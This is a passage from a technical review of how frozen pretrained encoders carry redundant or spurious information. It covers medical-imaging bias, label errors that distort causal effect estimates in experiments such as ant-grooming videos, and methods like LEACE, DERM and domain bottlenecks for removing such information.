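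Many of the later results also concern decoding. Yang and colleagues froze networks trained on chest X-rays, eye images and skin images in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), and found that the features held significant information about age, sex and race. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues compared a pretrained X-ray encoder's features between groups of patients and found significant differences in ten of 12 comparisons by sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that linear heads on a frozen encoder identified such attributes better than three experienced radiologists. It also reports consistent demographic bias in the model's diagnoses across datasets from several countries. The presence of both decodable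 attributes and unequal accuracy does not show that one causes the other.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes comparing many models to check whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups less equally.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure use separately from decoding. They took 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital and trained linear heads on six frozen encoders to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They then subtracted from the features everything that a linear model could predict from a given attribute, retrained the heads and recorded the drop in AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

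| Attribute | AUROC for decoding it | Drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to decode had the least effect. Across 24 attributes, how strongly the attribute was statistically associated with the finding explained about half of the variation in the performance drops, while differences between the encoders explained no measurable part of it. An attribute can produce a large drop without being spurious. For example, heart failure can cause fluid around the lungs.

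A small drop doesn't prove that the original head did not use the attribute either, because the retrained head may find the same information elsewhere. In the ridge example, when the ground agreed with the shape in 95% of cases and the penalty λ was 1, the head mislabelled every animal on unusual ground. Subtracting the part of the shape feature that the ground predicts leaves c − 0.9b, which always has the same sign as c. A retrained head then ranks every cow above every camel, and AUROC rises from 0.9975 to 1. By this measure the original head did not depend on the ground, although the ground caused all its errors. The results for sex and race therefore show that the heads at this hospital did not need the linear part of that information. More flexible classifiers could still decode sex and race after the subtraction, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

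Kim and colleagues did not test for harm at other hospitals. They explain that no public X-ray collection from elsewhere links the images to the necessary records of patients' other illnesses.

### Different disease rates and different labels

A head can also fail in a new population because the right prediction for the same image is different there. This is called concept shift, and it can occur even if the encoder holds no redundant information.

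One cause is that disease rates differ between groups. Glocker and colleagues report that in the Boston data, 27% of X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients show fluid around the lungs. Suppose an unclear shadow is three times as likely in an X-ray with fluid as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fluid is 53% for a White patient with such a shadow and 36% for a Black patient with one. A head that uses race in this way gives correct probabilities at this hospital, but with a threshold of 50% it misses more of the Black patients who have fluid. At a hospital where the rates are equal, its probabilities would also be wrong.

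In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers more often missed disease in under-served groups. Glocker and colleagues object that such studies split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both have the same imbalances. When they resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, part of the disparity disappeared. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the average gap in AUROC between racial groups, 0.069, was related to differences in how common the findings were. The gap was at least 30 times as large as the drop in AUROC from removing race, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow it.

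Differences in labelling practice are another cause. The labels in the Boston data come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. If radiologists at another hospital mention small amounts of fluid more often, the same X-ray can get a different label there. Changing the encoder would not solve this.

The Camelyon experiment largely avoids both problems. Tumour patches made up half of every training set and half of the test set, and each patch came from an area that experts had marked as entirely tumour or entirely normal. Heads trained on balanced data did well on the same test patches, so inconsistent labels cannot explain why the other heads failed. The tumour rate within each hospital did change, but that affects the correct prediction only if the tissue in a patch is ambiguous.

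Scanning the same slides on several devices also holds the patients and labels fixed. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study that did this and found that AUROC stayed largely stable but the predicted probabilities shifted. For example, if a new scanner adds 1 to every score ℓ, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a probability of 40% becomes 64%. A patient's predicted probability can then cross the threshold for a diagnosis without any change in the tissue.

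The same paper tested how well seven encoders could match a patch to the image of the same tissue among 256 patches made with a different scanner or stain. The encoders succeeded in 75–98% of cases across scanners and 56–83% across stains. The figures for stains are lower partly because those images show neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

Accuracy on familiar slides does not reliably predict robustness to changes in staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) simulated such changes for 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of tumours, and found only a weak relation between their AUROC on the original slides and their robustness. However, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in staining and scanner, and found several of them encouragingly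 robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

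## Can the errors distort a scientific experiment's result?

Scientists who film an experiment can label a few recordings by hand, train a head on a pretrained encoder with them, and use it to label the rest. They then estimate the treatment's effect from the labels. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, studied this method in an experiment on garden ants. Biologists wanted to know whether the kind of microparticle on an ant changes how much other ants groom it. In each group of three ants, they put one of two kinds, chosen at random, on one ant and filmed the group.

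Let T now stand for the treatment, 1 or 0, and let Y be 1 if a video frame shows grooming. Because chance decides which group gets which particle, the average treatment effect is simply

E[Y|T=1] − E[Y|T=0].

When a head labels the frames, its prediction g(X) replaces Y. A wrong label for a single frame then matters only if it changes the difference between the two averages.

### Which labelling errors cancel out?

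Let δ₁ and δ₀ be the averages of Y − g(X) in the two treatment groups. The estimated effect has a bias of δ₀ − δ₁. Suppose the true grooming rates are 30% and 20%. If the head predicts 25% and 15%, its errors cancel and the estimated effect is still the true 10 percentage points. If it predicts 25% and 20%, the estimated effect is 5 points, half the true effect.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) derives this bias for prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects a model's average prediction by its average error on a hand-labelled sample. A single correction estimated from both treatment groups together shifts both averages equally, so the bias in their difference remains. Collecting more hand labels doesn't help. A separate correction for each group would remove the bias but requires labels from both groups.

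A highly accurate model can still cause a large bias. Cadei and colleagues proved that a model with error rate ε can bias the estimated effect by as much as ε divided by the share of the smaller treatment group. With two equal groups, an error rate of 5% can shift the estimate by 10 percentage points, which is as large as the whole effect in the example.

Errors unrelated to the treatment can also distort the result. If a head mislabels a random 10% of frames in both groups, a true grooming rate of p is measured as 0.1 + 0.8p, and the estimated effect is a fifth too small. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes a similar problem with poverty estimates from satellite images. A model that minimises its prediction error makes predictions that are too close to the average, so it understates the difference between treated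 and untreated places, even in a randomised trial.

An accurate model may even miss the effect completely. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, describes a model that predicts people's consumption from their phone records. The model may rely largely on whether someone lives in a wealthy area, which a cash transfer doesn't change. In Reich's simulations, the standard deviation is 1,400 for stable differences between people and 600 for changes over time. By his formula, a model that captured only the stable part would explain 84% of the variation among untreated people, but it would estimate an effect of zero when the true effect is 200. Similarly, a treatment may change how much the ants in a video groom, but it doesn't change the pen marks under their dish, so a head that relies on the marks will tend to understate the effect.

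### The ant videos

The biologists filmed 44 usable ten-minute videos, and experts labelled all 52,800 frames, sampled at two per second. Cadei and colleagues then treated some of the labels as missing. They trained heads on six frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and varied the head, its training settings and the choice of labelled videos, which produced 6,480 models. They used the effect calculated from the experts' labels as the truth.

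Models with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on frames with and without grooming) above 95% still overestimated or underestimated the effect by up to 50%. Higher balanced accuracy went with a smaller error in the effect only up to about 90%. Choosing a model by its error in the effect on held-out labelled frames therefore works better than choosing it by accuracy. In the most realistic setting, with few labelled videos from only some of the batches, the model chosen by this error underestimated the effect by 11%, compared with 18% for the model chosen by accuracy.

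When labels were scarce, labelling randomly chosen videos gave estimates closer to the truth than labelling only certain batches or certain positions in the filming box. Rounding the head's probabilities to yes or no also increased the error. If the predicted probability of grooming is 0.6 in every frame of one group and 0.9 in every frame of the other, the estimated effect is 0.3, but after rounding, both averages are 1 and the estimated effect is 0.

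Cadei and colleagues name redundant information as one likely source of these errors. They expected the frozen encoders not to be minimal for this task, so the features could include information about the batch or the position, which a head might use. Their evidence is indirect. MAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, had the worst results. Its features differed much more between labelled and unlabelled videos when only certain positions had labels (a distance of 761) than when the labelled videos were chosen at random (275). The team suspects that MAE represents the background at the expense of the small ants. But a difference in features doesn't show that the head used it, and the other five encoders all had similar ranges of error.

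### Labelling a new experiment without new labels

In the 2024 study, some labels came from the experiment under analysis. In *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) consider a new experiment with no labels, using a head trained on an earlier, labelled one. They call two experiments similar if P(Y|X=x) is the same for every recording x that can occur in both. Two experiments are plausibly similar if an annotator trained on one could label the other without new instructions.

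The predicted labels give the right effect if the head meets a condition called conditional calibration:

E[Y − g(X) | T, W] = 0.

W stands for the covariates the analysis must adjust for, such as the batch or the time of day. The head may mislabel individual frames, as long as its predictions are right on average for every combination of treatment and covariates. If they are, a standard estimator that combines an outcome model with the treatment probabilities also gives valid confidence intervals.

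A head can meet this condition in the old experiment and fail in the new one. Cadei and colleagues give two examples:

- **Background.** A scientist labels only the first batch of nine videos. One dish in this batch contains untreated ants that rarely show the behaviour, and pen marks on the floor identify the dish. The head learns that these marks mean the behaviour is absent. In later batches, the ants in that dish may be treated, but the head still labels them like untreated ones.
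- **Treatments that look alike.** Two treatments leave the same visible liquid on the animals. In the old experiment, treated animals never show a certain behaviour, so the head learns that liquid rules it out. The new treatment may not suppress the behaviour, but the head will fail to report it.

More data of the same kind would help with the first problem if it included treated ants in the marked dish. It would not help with the second, because no treated animal in the old experiment shows the behaviour, so the new experiment contains feature values outside the training support. Cadei and colleagues argue that the model, like the annotators in a double-blind experiment, has to be blind to which animals received the treatment.

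They express this as a condition on the representation Z:

I(Z; T, W | Y) = 0.

Among frames with the same true label, the features must carry no information about the treatment T or the covariates W. When the recording determines the label, this condition is weaker than minimality. A minimal Z then holds only the label, so it meets the condition. A Z with redundant information can also meet it, provided that the redundant information is unrelated to T and W.

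### What the theorem guarantees

Their theorem states that the head gives the right effect in the new experiment under these assumptions:

- The true labels, if they were available, would be enough to identify the effect in both experiments.
- The two experiments are similar in the sense defined above.
- Z is sufficient in the old experiment, and the head is the best possible one there.
- P(Z|Y) is the same in both experiments.
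- I(Z;T,W|Y) = 0 in the new experiment.

In the proof, the last assumption makes the head's average prediction for frames with true label y the same in every treatment group. The assumption about P(Z|Y) makes this average the same as in the old experiment. The final step sets the average equal to y, which is generally true only if the recording determines the label.

For example, suppose half of the frames in both experiments show grooming, and each recording reduces to one feature that matches the true label 90% of the time, regardless of the treatment. The best head outputs 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the feature, so its average output is 0.82 for frames with grooming (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.18 for frames without. If the true grooming rates in the new experiment's two treatment groups are 70% and 30%, the average predictions are 62.8% and 37.2%. The estimated effect is then 25.6 points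 instead of 40, even though all the listed assumptions hold.

If the recording does determine the label, the other assumptions already rule out errors, so the condition on Z adds nothing. It is more useful for imperfect heads. In a randomised trial with a yes-or-no label, it implies

estimated effect = (m₁ − m₀) × true effect,

where m₁ and m₀ are the head's average predictions for frames with and without the behaviour. The head may then shrink the effect, but it cannot report an effect where none exists. It also cannot reverse the effect's sign as long as m₁ is larger than m₀.

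Checking the condition in the new experiment requires labels, because the condition concerns frames with the same true label. Cadei and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach a bet. They enforce the condition in the old experiment and hope it carries over to the new one more easily than calibration would.

### Reweighting the old experiment

Deconfounded Empirical Risk Minimization (DERM) is a proposed method for enforcing the condition. It gives each training frame a weight before training starts. The weights make every label that occurs in a given setting (a combination of treatment and covariates) equally common there. Each setting's total weight is proportional to the variance of its labels, so a setting where the label never varies gets no weight.

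Suppose two dishes supply equal numbers of frames, and the ants groom in 10% of the frames from dish A and 50% of those from dish B. The label variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so dish A gets 26% of the total weight and dish B gets 74%. In dish A, each frame with grooming has a weight of 2.65 and each frame without it has a weight of 0.29. Every frame in dish B has a weight of 1.47. Frames with grooming now carry half of each dish's weight, so the dish no longer helps to predict the label. If some label never occurs in one of the dishes, the weights cannot fully remove the relation between dish and label.

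Like retraining a head on balanced groups, this changes only the head, so it cannot make a frozen encoder's features meet the condition.

For the main test, the team ran a second ant experiment and used it as the old, labelled one. Its 44 videos, each 30 minutes long, had different lighting, treatments and colour marks. The team trained heads on five frozen encoders and applied them to the 2024 videos without using their labels. According to those labels, one kind of particle led to about 20 seconds more grooming per ten-minute video.

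Ordinary training consistently underestimated this effect or missed it. The team also tried two methods that use differences between groups of training data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to find features for which the same head is best in every group, and variance risk extrapolation (vREx) penalises differences in loss between groups. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) had already used the vREx penalty on the ant videos, with labels for some of them. On the unlabelled videos, both methods did better than ordinary training but still failed with some encoders. DERM was the only method that gave an acceptable estimate with all five encoders, and it never got the sign wrong.

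These results are encouraging, but the test was lenient because it counted an estimate as correct if its confidence interval overlapped the one from the human labels by at least a third. The test also covered only one new experiment, and the treatments were invisible in its videos, so it did not test the example of treatments that look alike.

### Digits with a known effect

The same paper tests DERM on CausalMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The label is the digit, the treatment is the pen colour, and the covariates are the background colour and whether the image has a wide border. The pen colour was assigned at random, and one colour raised the digit by 1.5 on average. The team trained a small network from scratch on 10,000 images, so the results are not about frozen encoders.

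The network then labelled images from the same population and from four others. In two of the four, the pen colour has no effect on the digit (the "linear" case), and in the other two it has a nonlinear effect. Wide borders appear in 2% of the training images, in 5% or 20% of the images under a "soft" shift, and in 50% under a "hard" one. The table shows the average bias in the estimated effect over 50 repetitions.

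| | Same population | Linear, soft shift | Linear, hard shift | Nonlinear, soft shift | Nonlinear, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Bias, ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Bias, vREx | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Bias, IRM | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Bias, DERM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

With ordinary training, the labels produce a clear effect in the two linear cases, although no effect exists. This may be because the team generated training images in which one combination of colours without a border always comes with the digit 0, so a network can label these images without reading the digit. Under the soft linear shift, the same combination makes up about four fifths of the images and comes with digits from 0 to 3. DERM gives these training images no weight, because their label never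 varies.

Under the hard shifts, DERM removes much less of the bias, probably because the training data contain so few images with a border. It also introduces bias in the original population, 0.10 with the main estimator and up to 0.32 with the three others. When label errors depend on the treatment, a better analysis of the same labels doesn't remove the resulting bias. With ordinary training, the bias under the soft linear shift was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all four estimators.

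### Features as controls

Researchers also use encoders in the reverse case, where the outcome is known but the treatment was not randomised. They use the features as controls, to make treated and untreated cases comparable. In *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) give the example of an economist who wants to know how price affects demand for cardigans in an online shop. Colour may affect both price and demand, and it is visible mainly in the photograph.

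Suppose half of the cardigans have a fashionable colour, and 80% of these have a high price, compared with 20% of the others. A fashionable colour increases sales by 10 and a high price reduces them by 5. If the features omit the colour, a high price appears to increase sales by 1 (−5 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1), because 80% of the high-priced cardigans have a fashionable colour, compared with 20% of the low-priced ones.

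The paper gives a general formula for this bias:

true effect − effect estimated with Z = E[(g* − g_Z)(α* − α_Z)].

Here g* is the expected outcome given the treatment and the full photograph and text, and g_Z is the expected outcome given the treatment and the features Z. The balancing weights α* and α_Z weight each case by one over the probability of the treatment it received, with a minus sign for untreated cases. In the example, the formula gives −6, the difference between −5 and 1.

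If Z preserves either the expected outcome or the balancing weights, one factor is zero, so there is no bias, whatever else Z leaves out. Omitting the colour would do no harm if it affected only the price or only demand. But a user can't reliably check this from the features, because the check requires a model of the full photographs and text. The paper therefore recommends reporting a range of effects based on how much the missing information could plausibly matter. A user can judge this by, for instance, removing the image features and measuring how much worse the predictions of price and demand get.

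Surplus features can also make the estimate less precise. If they predict the treatment almost perfectly, a few unusual cases get very large weights. For example, a case that received the treatment despite having only a 1% probability of receiving it gets a weight of 100. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues conclude that a coarser representation can give a better estimate even if its bias is larger.

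### When the controls contain the treatment

The problem is worse when the treatment itself is visible in the image. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) studies whether the skin tone of people in Instagram posts affects the number of likes. Lighting, styling and setting may also differ between posts and need to be controlled for, but the encoder features used to control for them also describe skin tone. The paper calls this visual treatment leakage and defines it as I(T;Z|X*) > 0, where T is the treatment, Z is the encoder's features and X* is the true confounders.

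A common estimator first predicts the outcome and the treatment from the controls. It then compares what is left over, T̃ = T − (predicted T) and Ỹ = Y − (predicted Y):

estimated effect = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².

If the features reveal the treatment completely, T̃ is always zero and the treatment's effect can't be estimated. Partial leakage, such as a noisy copy of the treatment among the controls, makes T̃ small. This would cause no bias if both predictions were the best possible, but real predictions contain errors, which affect the estimate more when the denominator is small.

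Liu and colleagues measured the harm in simulations with real image features, artificial outcomes and extra leakage that they added. The typical error in the estimated effect was 0.317 with the leaky features as controls and 0.168 with no controls. Their method makes a copy of each image with a different skin tone and trains an encoder to give both versions similar features. It lowered the error to 0.052. In a separate comparison, the full method had an error of 0.043, and a version without its two removal steps had an error of 0.050. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from other parts of the training.

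For the 232,089 real posts, the estimated effect of darker skin was +74 likes without controls, −1,455 with ordinary features and −522 with the new features. The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1,070 to +26. Nobody knows the true effect, so these figures show only how strongly the estimate depends on which features are controlled for.

In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem for video, using summaries taken from inside a generative model. To compare methods where the true effects are known, they built a benchmark of 10,000 Super Mario levels played by fixed programs.

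Redundant features can also mislead scientists who want to know for whom a treatment works. *From Tokens to Policy* (Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) simulated a treatment whose effect depended only on whether people in photographs wore a hat or glasses, then separately tested each of 9,216 features derived from a frozen encoder's output. As the sample grew, these tests flagged more features that were merely related to hats or glasses. A procedure that tested each feature after accounting for those already selected became better at finding the right two with larger samples.

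### Forecasts that ignore what the features reveal

Some forecasting models accept a planned future value of a variable, such as a price. Users can compare the forecasts for two plans and read the difference as the effect of changing the price. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested four such models in October 2026 on simulated series in which a third variable, the confounder, influenced both the control (such as the price) and the outcome. For comparison, Bai also simulated series in which the control varied independently of the confounder, as in an experiment.

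When the control had no effect on the outcome, the four models still estimated effects between 0.44 and 0.72 for the confounded series, but correctly estimated no effect for the randomised series. A simple regression that omitted the confounder was wrong by 0.42.

Bai then trained linear heads on the internal features of two of the models. The heads distinguished confounded from randomised series with 96% accuracy for Chronos-2 and 94% for TiRex-2. On confounded series, they also explained 71% and 86% of the variation in the true effect, respectively. But the models' forecasts used little of this information. When Bai supplied the future values of the confounder, a regression recovered the true effect, but Chronos-2 kept 58% of the gap between its answers for confounded and randomised series, and TiRex-2 kept all of it.

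In this case, the training objective causes the errors. Bai proves that even the best possible predictor of ordinary, non-experimental data gives associations in place of causal effects unless it has and uses the variables needed to adjust for confounding. Removing the surplus information from the features would not correct the forecasts and could remove information that a better output layer needs.

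Further training on 3,000 simulated randomised series, mixed with series like those from the original training, reduced Chronos-2's gap by 52% when its input included the confounder's past but not its future, and by 61% when it included both. Forecasting errors rose by 1–3%. On physical test devices with known effects, the retrained model still got the size of the response wrong. It predicted between 42% and 85% of the true effect in a wind tunnel, depending on which fan was the control, and between 115% and 152% in a light tunnel.

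## Can redundant information be removed from a frozen encoder?

A user who knows that the ground is misleading might want to remove information about it from the features before training the head. Because the encoder's weights stay fixed, the user has to edit its output or give it an extra input along with the image. Tavakoli and Bose proved that a suitable edit exists in principle, since a later stage can compress a sufficient Z into a minimal representation, but finding that edit is harder.

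### Erasing a concept with a linear edit

The simplest edit is a projection. The user trains a linear classifier to tell grass from sand, which gives a direction w of length 1 in the feature space, and replaces each vector z with z − (w·z)w. The edited vectors no longer vary along w. But the features may also describe the ground along other directions, so a new classifier can often still tell grass from sand. Iterative nullspace projection repeats the procedure many times, but this also removes a lot of other information. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds of it, used to remove part-of-speech information from the text encoder BERT, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of that information readable.

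LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one edit. It relies on a theorem that a linear head can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a concept if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the concept. The "if" part holds for any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error. With a convex loss, replacing each photograph's features with the average for its kind of ground never increases a linear head's average loss. If those averages are equal, the head then makes the same prediction for every photograph, so its loss on the real features can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

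The edit has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the features, so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the directions along which the whitened features vary together with the concept. For a concept with two values, there is only one.
3. Remove the part of each vector that lies along those directions.
4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

This edit changes the features the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that make the averages equal. The user has to supply the concept's value for every case used to fit the edit, but not for later cases.

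When 90% of the photographed animals stand on their usual ground, the average of c × b is 0.8, so erasing the ground from (c, b) leaves one varying feature, c − 0.8b.

| Photograph | Share | Feature after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 1.8 |
| Camel on sand | 45% | −0.2 |
| Camel on grass | 5% | −1.8 |

The average is zero on grass and zero on sand, so the guarantee holds. But the four kinds of photograph still have four different values, so the edited feature contains exactly as many bits about the ground as before. A nonlinear head can learn that 0.2 and −1.8 mean grass. Only the information that linear heads can use has fallen to zero, and only when it is measured with a convex loss. Guessing "grass" for every positive value would still be right 90% of the time, because the sign identifies the animal and most cows stand on grass.

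He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how well an attribute can still be predicted from real features after it is erased. They applied LEACE to face photographs from CelebA, using four frozen encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute of each pair as the label and the other as the concept to erase. On the data used to fit the edit, a linear classifier for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55, because the average features of photographs with and without the attribute were only approximately equal. Small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

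Stronger erasure, which would also block nonlinear classifiers, may not be feasible. *LEACE* notes that edits designed to defeat one type of nonlinear classifier have not worked well against others. It conjectures that blocking all of them without damaging the features requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the features could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### When the erased concept predicts the label

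In the table, erasing information about the ground also distorted the information about the animal. A cow on grass now scores 0.2 and a cow on sand 1.8, so a little noise in the features would cause errors mainly for cows on grass. He and colleagues proved that some such distortion is unavoidable whenever the concept and the label are related.

After LEACE erasure, any linear score that still differs on average between cows and camels must also differ on average between grass and sand for at least one of the two animals. This is because LEACE makes the overall average of every linear score the same on grass and sand. If a score were higher on average for cows, and each animal's average were the same on both grounds, the overall average would be higher on grass, where most animals are cows.

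He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use the tube as a shortcut. After erasure, linear heads had more trouble detecting treated cases than untreated ones.

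He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that equalises the averages within each label. Fitting it requires data annotated with both the label and the concept. In the two-feature example, it turns (c, b) into (c, 0.8c), which is minimal. The results for real X-rays were less clear-cut. The table gives AUROCs for features from RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays.

| | Original features | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
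|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The variant avoids most of the damage to the linear head but leaves the tube about as easy to detect from the features as LEACE does. It had few examples to learn from, since only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax. On CelebA, the variant helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly related. He and colleagues wanted to protect privacy in shared medical features, so they tested on new patients from the same hospital and did not measure errors in a new population.

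Kim and colleagues used linear subtraction to try to remove sex and race. This method requires knowing the attribute for every patient, and it can add information. Applied to the minimal feature c, it produces c − 0.8b, which identifies the ground although c alone does not. When He and colleagues tried it on their X-rays, a nonlinear classifier became better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with AUROC rising by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the encoder. The same effect may help explain why flexible classifiers could still decode sex and race so well after the subtraction.

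Retraining the head can also undo part of the benefit. In one test in *LEACE*, a linear head predicted people's professions from BERT features of their biographies. The typical gap between women and men in how often the head recognised a profession was 0.198. Erasing gender from the features lowered the gap to 0.084 and accuracy by two percentage points. Refitting the head to the edited features recovered a little accuracy but raised the gap to 0.158.

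### Entangled features

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested how well removal works when the user knows everything about the spurious feature. They used Waterbirds, where the background is known for every image, and added an outline of each bird. They trained linear heads on three frozen encoders.

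The first method drops neurons, the individual numbers in Z. It estimates how strongly each pixel influences each neuron, then compares the average influence of the bird's pixels with that of the background's. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, keeping the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A head trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so dropping neurons closed only about a third of the gap. With DINOv2, the same procedure made the results worse.

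The likely reason is that single neurons mix the bird with the background. Suppose one neuron outputs c + b and another c − b, where c encodes the animal and b the background. Both respond to the background as strongly as to the animal, so dropping either one doesn't isolate the animal. A head given only the first neuron receives 0 for both a cow on sand and a camel on grass. A head given both can add them to get 2c, so removing the background requires a new combination of neurons.

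In another test, the team randomly rotated the ResNet features so that every new coordinate mixed all the old ones. Selecting coordinates then gave only 55.8% accuracy in the worst group. ResNet neurons are therefore partly specialised. The rotation made much less difference for DINOv2, because its neurons were already mixed.

Dropping neurons may also fail to remove information because of the diffused redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found. If a hundred neurons each combine c and b in a different proportion, any two of them are enough to recover both. Real encoders behave somewhat like this. A head trained on k random neurons did about as well as one trained on the k directions along which the features vary most, once k was large enough. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to images, a random tenth of the neurons had a similarity above 0.9 to the whole layer, on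 a scale from 0 to 1. Training methods that discourage correlations between neurons did not remove this redundancy, though narrower layers had less of it. Dropping neurons can also lower accuracy much more for some classes than for others.

Darbinyan and colleagues therefore looked for better combinations of neurons. They trained a linear autoencoder, which transforms the features into a new vector and then reconstructs the originals from it. The new vector has three parts:

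- one that must predict the bird type,
- one that must predict the background, and
- one for whatever else the reconstruction needs.

A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the first two parts. The method requires a background label for every training image, but no outlines. Before training, the team repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common. Bird type and background are then unrelated, which avoids the conflict that He and colleagues describe. With this balancing, even ordinary LEACE leaves exactly c in the two-feature example.

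| ResNet-50 features given to the head | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons that respond most to the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Bird part, reduced to its 20 main directions | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All features, head trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

Keeping the 20 main directions of the original features, without the autoencoder, lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%. Evidently, the background is prominent in those directions and became less so only after the autoencoder separated it from the bird.

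Redundant information can be removed from a frozen encoder's features, but in this experiment removing it did no better than leaving the features alone and balancing the head's training data, which requires the same background labels. The autoencoder may still be useful if the rare groups are too small to train a head on. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and with another encoder, RegNetY, the autoencoder did no better than dropping neurons.

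### A bottleneck between encoder and head

Ruan and colleagues proved that a safe representation takes the same set of values in every population. To approximate one, they froze CLIP and added a small network after it. They trained this network so that its output helped predict the label but revealed as little as possible about which population an image came from.

For the second goal, training measures how similar each image's output vector is to those of the other images in its batch. If a share q of the total similarity belongs to images from other populations, the loss increases by −λ ln q, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of −ln q is 1.39 when q is 0.25 and 0.29 when q is 0.75. Training therefore makes the output vectors for photographs and sketches of the same thing more similar. For labelled data, the team used a version that penalises only the information about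 the population that the output adds to the label. The user must specify the population of every training image, and the images must come from at least two populations.

They tested this domain bottleneck on DomainBed, a collection of datasets that each contain several populations, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They left one population out of training and measured accuracy on it, then repeated this for each population and averaged the accuracies. The results are from 2022 and are for the smaller of two CLIP models.

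| Features given to the head | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 81.1% | 90.3% | 70.6% | 29.6% | 47.7% |
| CLIP and small network, no bottleneck | 81.3% | 91.2% | 70.6% | 36.4% | 46.8% |
| CLIP and small network, with bottleneck | 82.3% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

The bottleneck improved four of the five scores by one or two percentage points over the same network without it. It made no difference on TerraIncognita, which consists of camera-trap pictures like those of Beery and her co-authors. An ordinary, fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 53.0% there, far above CLIP. The team suspects that CLIP's pretraining data contained few such pictures, and a bottleneck cannot add features that the encoder lacks.

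Access to data from the test population mattered far more. With the larger CLIP model, the bottleneck scored 40.6% on TerraIncognita when that population was left out of training and 76.5% when it was included. Even the 40.6% result made some use of the test population, because the team chose the training settings by accuracy on it.

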